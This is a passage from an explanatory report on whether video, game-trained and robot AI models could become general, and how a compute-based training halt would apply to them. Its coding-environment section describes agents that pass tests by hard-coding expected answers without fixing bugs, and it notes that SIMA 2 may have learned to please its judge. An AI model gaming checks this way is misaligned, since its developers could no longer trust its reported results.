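The main evidence that video models have unexpectedly broad abilities comes from Veo 3, a video generator that Google announced in May 2025. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025) tested it by giving it a starting image and a written instruction, then checking whether the eight-second video it generated solved the task. For a maze, the image showed a red circle at the start and a green one at the end, and the instruction was to slide the red circle along the white path to the green one.

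They generated 18,384 videos. They made 12 attempts at each of 62 tasks, including removing blur, predicting whether objects float, rolling a burrito and sorting numbers, and judged success by eye. They measured performance on seven other tasks more carefully. The first four rows of the table give the best of ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 2 | Veo 3 | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlining edges in photographs | Not given here | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialized model |
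| Separating the objects in an image | Not given here | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | About chance | 93% | A perfect model should score 100% |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 14% | 78% | Nano Banana did as well or better on rectangular mazes but failed on irregular ones |
| Analogies involving reflection or rotation | Below chance | Below chance | Chance is 33% |

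Allowing ten attempts makes the model look more reliable than it is. A model with a one-in-seven chance of solving a maze on each try would succeed at least once in ten tries 78% of the time, and someone would have to pick out the right video. Results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On a task that involved completing random symmetrical patterns, the best prompt scored 64 percentage points higher than the worst. Veo 3 also failed to show how to fold laundry or move a sofa between rooms through a small door.

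A language model rewrites prompts before they reach Veo, so it may be responsible for some of the results. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To test whether it could have solved other tasks too, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the images for three important ones, including the mazes, and it couldn't reliably solve them. Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes typed out as text but worse on 9×9 ones. Veo's ability to solve mazes therefore seems to come from the video model itself.

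Later tests were less favorable. In October 2025, Ziyu Guo and colleagues introduced a benchmark called MME-CoF and found that Veo 3 handled short, local visual reasoning fairly well but struggled with long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They concluded that it could not yet reason reliably on its own. A month later, Jingqi Tong and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Sora 2 spoke the correct final answer in its videos for 92% of the problems they used from MATH, a set of competition math problems. The solutions written on screen were mostly flawed or incoherent, even when the final answer was right. The team attributed the score mostly to the prompt rewriter, which revises the prompt before the video is generated. Alibaba's Wan 2.5, which lets users switch rewriting off, got almost nothing right without it.

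Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to GPT-3, which also lost to specialized systems on many tasks and later replaced most of them. Veo 3's improvement over Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, is a fair reason to take the comparison seriously. But the researchers predict a general-purpose model for vision, and nothing in their results suggests that more video would teach Veo to write software or read a contract.

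### How much comes from language models

Language models also contribute in ways less visible than the prompt rewriter. Web videos rarely come with good descriptions, so developers have general models write captions for the training clips. OpenAI described doing this for the first Sora in 2024, and according to Google's model card, several Gemini models wrote captions for Veo 3 at different levels of detail. A caption such as "a glass tips over and water spreads across the table" identifies the objects and events that matter in the clip. Video generators also need a text encoder, a language network that turns the caption into numbers. Nvidia's Cosmos world models use one from T5, a Google language model that predates GPT-3.

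V-JEPA 2's encoder and Dreamer 4 learned without text, which limits the requests they can handle. Dreamer 4 accepts a code for one of 20 Minecraft tasks. V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about a video only when connected to a language model, which its developers did with good results. Like the protein hybrids, the combined system learned its language from text.

These models differ greatly in how much compute their training used. By the rule of thumb, one pass over the Minecraft recordings takes Dreamer 4's main network about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP, so training could include about 20 passes before reaching the MIRI draft's approval threshold. V-JEPA 2's largest encoder probably took about 10^22 FLOP, if each of its 252,000 training steps used around 3,000 clips, as its predecessor's did. Nvidia trained the first Cosmos models on 10,000 H100 chips over three months. At full speed, the chips would have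 performed nearly 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at a tenth of that speed, the whole family of models would have used eight times the draft's cap for a single run. Google has not disclosed compute figures for Veo 3 or Genie 3.

The MIRI draft would therefore stop training of the largest video models along with the largest language models. A halt that covered only language models would still let developers train the largest video models, and they could keep using existing language models to caption the training videos.

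### What a general agent must know

Some researchers expect world models to lead to general agents, and a theorem connects the two, though only in one direction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent counts as capable if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can observe what this agent does when given various goals can work out every P, with an error of at most

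√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on some unknown fraction of pushes. The robot can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 pushes or more than 30 times, and it has to commit to one option with its first move. A capable robot commits to the likelier one. If we repeat the offer with 31, 32 and so on, the robot eventually switches, and we can tell from that point how often the door opens. A robot with no information about the door couldn't choose well, so its behavior must contain that information.

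For an agent at least 90% as good as the best possible, and an event with a 50% chance, the error is at most 25 percentage points when n is 10 and 7.5 points when n is 100, so agents that can pursue longer goals must know more. But for an event with a 1% chance, the bound at n = 100 is 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may know nothing about rare events. The same team also proves that an agent that cares only about the next step needs no world model.

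The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out anything irreversible. The real world meets none of these conditions. In a simulated environment with 20 states, however, the team found that the method still recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the result may hold under somewhat weaker assumptions. "General" also has a limited sense here. An agent that could reach any goal in Minecraft would count as general without knowing anything about the world outside the game.

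A good world model does not necessarily yield a general agent. AlphaZero started with the rules of Go, which are a perfect world model of the game, but it still had to learn which moves to choose. With unlimited computation, an agent could use an accurate model to find the best action for any well-defined goal. In practice, even a 20-step plan with five options at each step has about 95 trillion variants. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can have a good world model and still fail because it plans badly. People who played inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks, but the agent that trained there rarely found a diamond. Genie 3 doesn't pursue goals at all. When its developers placed an agent in its worlds, Genie 3 received only the agent's movements and generated what came next.

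The theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, whether it was trained on video, text or anything else, so a language model that became a capable agent would also have to contain a world model.

### Main route or component?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks language models are a dead end on the way to general intelligence. He left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can predict the physical world. His evidence was that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do new tasks without training. *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), IT之家's Chinese summary of the speech, reports his explanation that predicting the next word works well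 in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but most information about the real world is unpredictable. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun co-wrote, applies this view by learning to ignore whatever can't be predicted. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this approach as a shift from generating every detail to predicting the relevant ones.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter of Google DeepMind's Genie team call world models a "key stepping stone" to general intelligence because they can give agents an unlimited variety of places to practice. On this view, the general ability would come from the agent rather than the world model, and the agent may well be built on a language model.

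The evidence so far fits the component view better. A robot that can handle new objects after 62 hours of recordings supports LeCun's point about efficiency. But no model trained without language has shown abilities beyond perception and fairly short physical tasks, while general models trained largely on text have started to do physical science, as GPT-6 did with proteins. LeCun's case would look much stronger if a system like V-JEPA 2, given far more video and no text, learned to plan over hours or to work out an abstract rule. That result would also be a problem for any halt that covered only language models, because the most important research would be exempt.

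## Could agents trained in simulated environments become general agents?

Reinforcement learning agents that start from scratch in simulated worlds can learn to solve unfamiliar tasks within minutes, but only if those tasks are made of the same parts as the ones they practiced on. The agents that do best at unfamiliar games now start from general-purpose models. AI companies also train language models in simulated environments that contain working software instead of game worlds.

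This research aims for open-ended learning, in which new tasks keep appearing so that the agent always has more to learn. This requires a generator that makes tasks, a curriculum that selects the ones worth practicing, and an agent that can adapt to tasks it has not seen.

### Generating tasks and choosing among them

DeepMind's XLand is the best-known generator. It builds a small 3D landscape out of tiles, scatters colored objects around it, places up to three players in it and gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues calculate in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) that a nine-by-nine-tile world has more than 10^16 possible layouts and that the goals allow more than 10^37 two-player games.

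At any given moment, most of those tasks would teach the agent nothing, because it can already do them or has no chance of succeeding. One way to find the useful ones is to calculate regret:

regret = best achievable score − agent's score

| Task | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch a ball in an open room | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Fetch a ball sealed behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
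| Combine two objects to make a ball | 80 | 30 | 50 |

A curriculum that picked the task with the lowest score would keep sending the agent to the sealed ball. One that picked the task with the highest regret would choose the third task. If practice raised the agent's score there to 75, the regret would drop to 5 and the curriculum would move on.

The catch is that nobody knows the best achievable score for billions of generated tasks. AdA, XLand's successor, estimates regret from how badly the agent predicts its own rewards. At each step, the software calculates

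error = | reward received + γ × reward expected from now on − reward expected a moment ago |

where γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the agent expected 20 more points, then received 1 and now expects only 9. Ignoring γ, the error is 10. On an impossible task the agent soon learns to expect nothing and gets nothing, so the error is zero.

The software keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the largest average errors. One time in five, it draws a task from the archive and trains the agent on it. The rest of the time, it tries the agent on a new random task, without any training, and adds that task to the archive if its error is larger than the smallest one there. Only the last attempt at each task counts, because the agent's errors while it is still exploring don't reflect what it can eventually do. One weakness of relying on errors is that a task with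 random outcomes keeps producing them however much the agent practices.

### XLand and AdA

XLand used a cruder filter. Before training on a task, the software compared ten attempts by the agent with ten by a player that pressed buttons at random. It rejected the task if the random player did well, if the agent couldn't reliably beat the random player, or if the agent already scored highly. Without the filter, the score the agent exceeded on 90% of tasks was about 65% lower.

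In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the fifth and final generation trained for 200 billion steps across about 700,000 games. At XLand's speed of 7.5 steps a second, a person would need about 850 years to play that much.

The team tested the agents on 11,746 generated tasks they had not trained on. The final agent scored some points on every task that a person could solve. It also did well on several familiar games that the team designed by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. In one world with no ramp to the upper floor, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed up. Stooke and colleagues avoid calling this planning, since the agent may just move things around when it is stuck.

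In other hand-made tests, the agents' abilities closely matched what the generator had produced in training. Training worlds never contained a pit without an exit, and when the team added one, the agents walked in and stayed there. They couldn't build several ramps in a row. They also failed to lead another player to a chosen spot, even though that player was programmed to follow them.

Broad practice made later learning faster. After 30 more minutes of training on a single hand-made task, the agent learned to lead the follower. Across a set of such tasks, this extra training raised the average score from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum, while agents trained from scratch for 30 minutes reached 9%.

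*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that had to learn during the test. The team added hidden rules to XLand. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touched. AdA got several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its parameters stayed fixed during testing, so it could improve only by remembering earlier attempts, much as a language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

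The generator could produce over 10^40 tasks, and the team used a pool of 25 billion. AdA trained for 100 billion steps. On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, it scored higher with more attempts. On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA and human players improved at a similar pace, although the players complained of lag that may have lowered their scores.

AdA had the same kind of weakness as its predecessor. It couldn't solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could, because such situations hardly ever occur in XLand. Larger networks gained more than small ones when the team expanded the task pool from 200 million to 25 billion, which suggests that a big network will overfit if the generator's tasks aren't varied enough. A person still has to devise new kinds of tasks, even though generating more of the existing kinds is easy.

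Training agents in simulation took a lot of compute by the standards of academic research, but not by those of a halt. AdA took five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU v3 devices. If each device was one chip running at full speed, that comes to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The real figure is probably lower, since the chips must wait for the simulator, so AdA would fall near the MIRI draft's 10^22 approval threshold. A single XLand agent used less, though DeepMind trained populations of them.

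### Is open-endedness essential?

AdA was still improving when training stopped, but it would not have improved forever. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that after about a month of training it was producing little that was new, because its world and its network were both too limited. Hughes and one co-author, Feryal Behbahani, had led the AdA project.

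They define open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as inventions or strategies. Let L(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting item T after studying everything up to item t. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, some item T′ after T has L(t, T′) > L(t, T), so there is always something harder to predict further on.
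- Learnability: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T, so studying more of the series always helps.

A television showing static fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. One that keeps switching to random, unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

AlphaGo passes because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could then learn from, but it only plays Go. A language model trained on a fixed dataset is broad, but it fails on novelty because an observer who had learned the dataset would eventually find nothing new in its output.

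Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence must discover things nobody knows yet, because it must do many things better than any person can. Discovery is a cycle of guessing, testing and adjusting, and written records seldom capture that cycle well enough for a model to learn it by reading. A superhuman system therefore has to generate its own experience. It also needs some sense of which discoveries matter, since the possible experiments are endless and most are uninteresting. Earlier open-ended systems lacked this sense, but models trained on human writing have it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that combining such models with open-ended systems could lead to superhuman AI, perhaps in only a few more steps.

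The claim that open-endedness is "essential" is the weakest part of the argument. The definition requires endless novelty, but a system that improved for ten years and then stopped could still outperform everyone at everything. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended for a limited time, but AdA meets that looser definition for a month and nobody would call it superhuman. The more practical claim, that practice adds something reading can't, has held up better. DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models improved by learning from their own attempts, though at problems that people had chosen for them.

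Hughes and colleagues also concede the main objection to training in simulated worlds alone. A world of colored blocks contains no medicine, law or history, so an agent can't learn about them there however long it plays. If the argument is right, a general agent has to start from a general-purpose model, and a halt on general-purpose training would restrict those models.

### What SIMA 2 gets from Gemini

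Google DeepMind has since built such a combination, SIMA 2, which it announced in November 2025. SIMA 2 plays 3D video games by watching the screen and controlling a keyboard and mouse. It appears to have no successor yet, and Google DeepMind's home page still linked to it in early November 2026.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built by fine-tuning Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, on recordings of human gameplay, most of them with written instructions. In some sessions, one person told another what to do, so that each instruction came before the action. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of recordings. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved game state, an instruction and a program to check the result. The training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including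 No Man's Sky and Valheim.

The published comparisons partly explain where SIMA 2's skill comes from. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks in the training games and the much larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players. A general model therefore doesn't learn to play 3D games from text, images and video alone.

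The developers did not run the opposite test, which would give the same game training to a network without Gemini's pretraining. The closest comparison is the first SIMA, from 2024, which learned language from scratch and succeeded about half as often. But SIMA 2 also had extra training data and a reinforcement learning stage, so the gap can't all be credited to Gemini.

Gemini's contribution is clearest in results that game training can't explain. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its game instructions were in English. When told to find a house "colored like a ripe tomato", it goes to the red one. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while the first SIMA completed tasks in only two. Gemini's training data presumably included a great deal of text about Minecraft. SIMA 2 also did much better than its predecessor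 in ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024. People new to these games succeeded on their first try at only 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA.

Practice at game tasks such as chopping wood and building shelters gave Gemini a new skill, but there is no sign that it improved the model's reasoning. After both stages of training, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science. The paper calls these losses modest, though the last one seems larger than that. They occurred even though the team mixed ordinary Gemini training data into the fine-tuning to limit them.

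The team also replaced the generator and the curriculum with Gemini. In the game ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks that SIMA 2 could probably do, and another watched the video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. At first it succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds its average score passed the success threshold on all of them. The same kind of Gemini judge supplied both the training reward and these scores, so some of that gain may reflect learning what the judge scores highly. A separate test gives stronger evidence of improvement. Following a person's instructions, the improved agent got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

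In a smaller experiment, SIMA 2 practiced in cities generated by Genie 3 and then also did better at most tasks in generated natural landscapes. Because Genie 3 generates the worlds, nobody has to program each kind, which eases the limit that held back AdA. However, the tasks were mostly about finding things, and SIMA 2 has a short memory and struggles with long tasks and precise movements.

### Environments made of real software

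SIMA 2 practiced on tasks with the same structure as those AI companies now use to train language models for programming and office work.

| Environment | Starting point | Instruction | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLand and AdA | Generated landscape with objects | Goal in a simple formal language | Program reads the positions of objects |
| SIMA 2 | Saved moment in a video game | Sentence in English | Program reads the game's state or the text on screen |
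| Coding | Software project just before someone fixed a bug | The bug report | The project's automated tests |
| Computer use | Virtual computer with files and applications | Request such as "total these invoices" | Script inspects the finished file |

The curriculum principle applies to all four. Like the mathematics problems used with GRPO, the bugs in a coding environment have to be ones the model can fix some of the time. Companies could have learned this without games, though. Bauer and colleagues compare their method to the "zone of proximal development", a much older idea about how children learn.

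Software projects differ from XLand mainly in what they contain. People wrote the software for their own purposes, and fixing it may take some knowledge of accounting, networking or medical records. The model has much of that knowledge from pretraining and practices using it on work that somebody wanted done. Fixing bugs is also immediately useful, including to the people who build AI models, unlike tagging opponents in XLand.

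Coding agents overfit differently from XLand agents, which fail when tested on something their environment generator never produced. A coding agent can learn to pass the tests without fixing the bug, for instance by writing a program that returns the expected answers only for the tested cases. Better tests help, but writing them takes skilled labor.

Training in these environments also takes little enough compute that some of it could continue under a halt. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 makes a million attempts at coding tasks, and each attempt is 50,000 tokens long. Generating the attempts and training on them takes roughly 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, or 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP in total. The MIRI draft's limit for further training of an existing model would allow nearly seven million such attempts, but it would still constrain a company that wanted to train on hundreds of millions.

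### Could a lab call it game research?

The limits in the MIRI draft don't depend on a training run's purpose, so a new SIMA would have the same 10^23 FLOP limit on further training as a coding assistant built from the same Gemini model.

How a system is labeled would matter under a halt that exempted games or covered only chatbots. In its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind described SIMA 2 as an "interactive gaming companion" and as a milestone in research on general and helpful AI agents. Both descriptions are accurate, so a company seeking permission to train such a system could use whichever one helped its application.

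The most useful question for an inspector is whether a run starts from random parameters or from a general-purpose model. An agent that starts with random parameters in a world of colored blocks can become very good at moving blocks. A run that starts from a general-purpose model trains that model further, and the environment only determines which skills the run adds.

SIMA 2 works only from the picture on the screen and outputs key presses and mouse movements, which is also how an agent uses a spreadsheet or a web browser. A developer could replace the game with an email program and keep most of the training code. An exemption for games would have to list the permitted environments, and someone would have to check them, because a game in which players write working programs to control robots is also a coding environment.

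The training data would also need checking. SIMA 2's developers had a good reason to mix ordinary training data into the fine-tuning, but another company could use the same reason to disguise continued general training as game training. Comparing the model's test scores before and after the run would help. SIMA 2 got worse at programming, mathematics and science, so a "game" run that made a model much better at programming would be suspicious. A model could also learn to pursue long tasks more persistently without improving on any exam, so the comparison should include office work on a computer.

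Research on agents trained from scratch would be easier to exempt, since nothing suggests that another agent like AdA would become general. This research could still produce better curricula and training algorithms, and the people who develop them also work on general models. At least five of the people credited on AdA, including Karol Gregor and Satinder Singh Baveja, are also credited on SIMA 2.

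## Do robot models develop general ability or borrow it?

Most leading robot models begin as SIMA 2 did, with a general-purpose model that already handles language and images. Developers then train it further on recordings of robots at work to produce what roboticists call a vision-language-action model. It learns to move from the recordings, but its ability to recognize unfamiliar objects or understand unusual requests comes largely from the general model, and robot training often damages that ability. In the fall of 2026, general-purpose models began to beat dedicated robot models on some tests of robot control.

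### From web images to moving arms

One of the best-documented examples is *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which the startup Physical Intelligence set out to build a robot that could tidy homes it had never seen. The company started from PaliGemma, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters trained on images and text from the web. The robots have two arms, a wheeled base and four cameras, and the model must output 18 or 19 numbers, such as a target position for each joint, 50 times a second.

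A language model writes tokens, so one approach is to round each number to one of a fixed set of values and give each value its own token. One second of movement then takes 50 × 18 = 900 tokens. A compression scheme called FAST uses fewer. It describes each joint's path as a sum of smooth waves, much as a JPEG file describes a picture, then rounds the sizes of the waves and merges common combinations into single tokens. The model still has to write those tokens one after another. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that with FAST, π0.5's predecessor π0 needed about 750 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card to plan one second of movement.

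Flow matching, a relative of diffusion, is faster. Developers attach a second, smaller network called an action expert, which reads the base model's internal representation of the scene and the instruction. During training, the software mixes the correct movement a with random noise ω:

mixture = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. The expert sees the mixture and learns to predict ω − a, the gap between the noise and the movement. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes a tenth of the predicted gap, ten times over. If a joint should go to 0.4 and the noise happens to be 1.0, the gap is 0.6, and ten steps of 0.06 arrive at 0.4.

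π0.5 trained in two stages. For the first 280,000 steps it treated everything as tokens. The data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in around 100 homes, along with recordings of other robots and web data for captioning pictures, answering questions and locating objects. The chores made up only 2.4% of the examples. For another 80,000 steps the team added the action expert and kept some web data in the mix to protect what the base model had learned earlier. The finished model first writes itself a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement.

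The robot model worked in three real homes that were not in its training data, on tasks lasting two to five minutes. In mock homes, the version trained in 104 locations did about as well as one trained in those same homes.

### What the base model contributes

The starkest results come from RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind system. A 5-billion-parameter version that started from random parameters succeeded in about 9% of tests with new objects, backgrounds and rooms. The same network reached about 42% when it started from a web-trained model, and a 55-billion-parameter version with web data in the training mix reached about 63%.

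Physical Intelligence removed one kind of data at a time from the training of its robot model π0.5. Without web data, the model's scores on four household chores, with ten trials of each, showed no statistically significant change. But it became significantly worse at picking up kinds of objects that were missing from the robot data, and at choosing the next step of a chore. Removing the recordings of other robots lowered all its scores. The model's ability to work in an unfamiliar kitchen therefore came mostly from varied robot data, while web data helped more with working out what a request referred to. The experiment understates the value of general training because every version started from PaliGemma, a general vision-language model.

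Black and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the planner, with π0.5 carrying out its instructions. GPT-4 did worse than every other planner they tested, while π0.5 with its own planning beat a human expert who chose each step. In early 2025, then, a general model with no robot training planned poorly for a robot.

### How robot training damages the base

A new action expert starts with random parameters, so its early errors are large and carry little information about the task. If training passes the corrections back into the base model, they disturb what it has already learned. Driess and colleagues asked π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of trash instead. They compared several ways of training the base model.

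| What changes the base model during robot training | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (a frozen base) | 0% success |
| The action expert's errors (π0) | About 10 plans a second, but worse at following instructions |
| Action tokens alone (π0 with FAST) | Follows instructions, but about 1.3 plans a second |
| Action tokens and web data, with the expert's errors blocked | Follows instructions at the action expert's speed |

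The last recipe is called knowledge insulation. The name can mislead, because the base still learns from action tokens and general web data, and is shielded only from the action expert's corrections. The 0% result for a frozen base matters most for a halt, because it means these developers could not simply attach a controller to an existing model.

Other teams have seen similar damage. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model for laboratory robots that starts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reports that when the developers let the expert's corrections through, the model got worse at following instructions and locating rare instruments. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) compared robot models with the vision-language models they started from. It tested the models' internal representations instead of their actions, so that clumsy movements couldn't hide what a model knew. The robot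 models could still use simple visual distinctions, but they did markedly worse on questions that needed broader knowledge.

How well insulation works by itself is less clear. Most insulated systems also train the base on action tokens, so they differ from ordinary systems in two ways. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) varied the two separately and found that the effect of the expert's corrections depends on whether the base is also learning from action tokens. The tokens could therefore be responsible for much of the benefit credited to insulation.

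Evidence of improvement is thinner and comes from models that plan rather than move. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning) answer questions about physical scenes and direct other models. Version 1.6, introduced in April (Graesser and Xu, 2026, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*), can read the needle on a pressure gauge. It beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash at pointing, counting and judging whether a task had succeeded, according to DeepMind's announcement as excerpted by Human Progress. The gains in spatial reasoning are real, but the two models may differ in more than their robot data.

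### General-purpose models at the controls

The newest dedicated system is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced on November 10, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* says it can run table-top arms or a whole humanoid, including hands with 22 separate movements. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports tests on more than 200 real tasks, such as pipetting liquid and tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on task type, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

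In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into production order with 96% success. An ER model tracked the job while 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts or the pace of the line, so it is hard to say how close this is to ordinary factory work.

Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) provided strong evidence that a dedicated robot model may not be necessary. General-purpose models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, by writing and running code. Each model got five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

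OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Handling objects was far less reliable. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry went into the washing machine. Physical Intelligence had a real robot putting dishes in sinks and clothes in baskets in 2025, but the tests are too different to compare directly.

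Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers a wider range of systems, combining several robot benchmarks into an index that rates each system by its odds of beating π0. The leader's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places. On precision tasks, the leader's odds rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress. Playground also notes that robots remain slow, that most real-robot tasks are unsolved, and that the smartest systems cost the most to run.

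In RoboColiseum, another simulated contest, four general-purpose models easily beat the specialists at following instructions and understanding space, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. But all four lost to a specialized model called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. The instruction-following tests took an average of 32.5 minutes even with every aid switched on, and 58 minutes when the software stopped reporting how far each movement had missed its target.

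A general model's success also depends on how it connects to the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Robot-Use Agents*, from an MIT researcher, gives a practical reason to keep such controllers: language models are slow to respond and usually have to send their commands over the internet.

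### What robotics could give back

Physical common sense is the most obvious candidate for a general ability that robot models could develop themselves. In RoboColiseum, a model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly until a prompt told it to hold the handles, and then it lifted the pot with both hands. Robot recordings contain thousands of such lessons because they show what a hand did and what happened next, but the recordings are still scarce. The 400 hours of chores used to train π0.5 contain about 1.3 billion joint and wheel values, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The camera footage from those hours holds much more information, but web video already supplies far more footage.

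That could change during a long halt. A fleet of 100,000 robots working eight hours a day would record about 290 million hours a year, roughly 730,000 times as much as π0.5's household data. Much of it would be repetitive, and nobody has shown that movement data on this scale improves a model at anything but movement. If it did, the data would be accumulating in work exempt from the halt.

Robotics may have more to offer in fast control. Pairing a large, slow model with a small network that takes its internal state as input might suit live conversation or an agent that plays a fast video game. Insulation could help any developer add a new kind of output to an existing model without making the rest of the model worse. But roboticists took most of the components of these methods from other fields. Flow matching came from image generation, the token-merging step in FAST came from language models,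 and the idea of giving each kind of data its own parameters came partly from models that handle text and speech.

Robot models can also adapt quickly to unfamiliar robots. Gemini Robotics 2, the version before 2.5, can do so in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. General models have less to gain here, since Astra learned the toy piano with only five practice episodes and its own notes.

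### If a halt exempted robots

A strict halt on general-purpose training would slow robotics. The sudden gains in Playground's index came with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and a halt would prevent new models of that kind. Existing models could still write robot code and supervise controllers. If the halt covered only language models, some developers might build on video models instead. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes GR-2, which learned to generate video before it learned to act.

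If the rules also banned further training of existing models, they would block the recipe behind π0.5. The MIRI draft is less strict because it limits further training by the amount of compute used. If each of π0.5's training examples contained about 1,000 tokens, mostly from camera images, then by the rule of thumb the full 360,000 steps would need about 1,500 examples each to reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and about 15,000 each to reach its limit for existing models. Training robot models of this size could probably continue under the draft.

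A robotics exemption with no size limit would be much riskier than one with a limit, because a company could use it to keep training its strongest general model, as it could with a similar exemption for games. Inspectors could not treat web data in the training data as a sign of cheating, because leaving it out makes the robot perform worse.

Limiting the size of the base model would hinder roboticists fairly little. A controller has to react many times a second, which very large models can't yet do, and both π0.5 and LabVLA use bases of only 3 or 4 billion parameters. Planners such as the Gemini Robotics-ER models are harder to classify as specialized or general. They can be larger and slower, they reason in ordinary language, and version 1.6 can search the web by itself. A robotics exemption that covered their training would therefore cover general-purpose models with some extra training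 on tasks such as reading gauges.

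## When does narrow training produce broad capability?

Robot models, game-playing agents and hybrid science models have mostly taken their breadth from a general model already trained on a great deal of human text. Some researchers think general ability appears whenever training tasks are varied enough, and that text is the most varied collection available. If so, a model could also become general by training in enough simulated worlds, and a halt that exempted such training would leave a second route to general AI open. Others think nothing can replace text, because people have written down facts and arguments about almost every subject.

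Eric Drexler, an engineer who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone needs a single general system. He argued that narrow systems can stay narrow and, in large enough numbers, supply nearly all the value people hope to get from general AI. If he is right, the world would lose fairly little from a halt on general-purpose training.

### Memorizing tasks or learning to solve them

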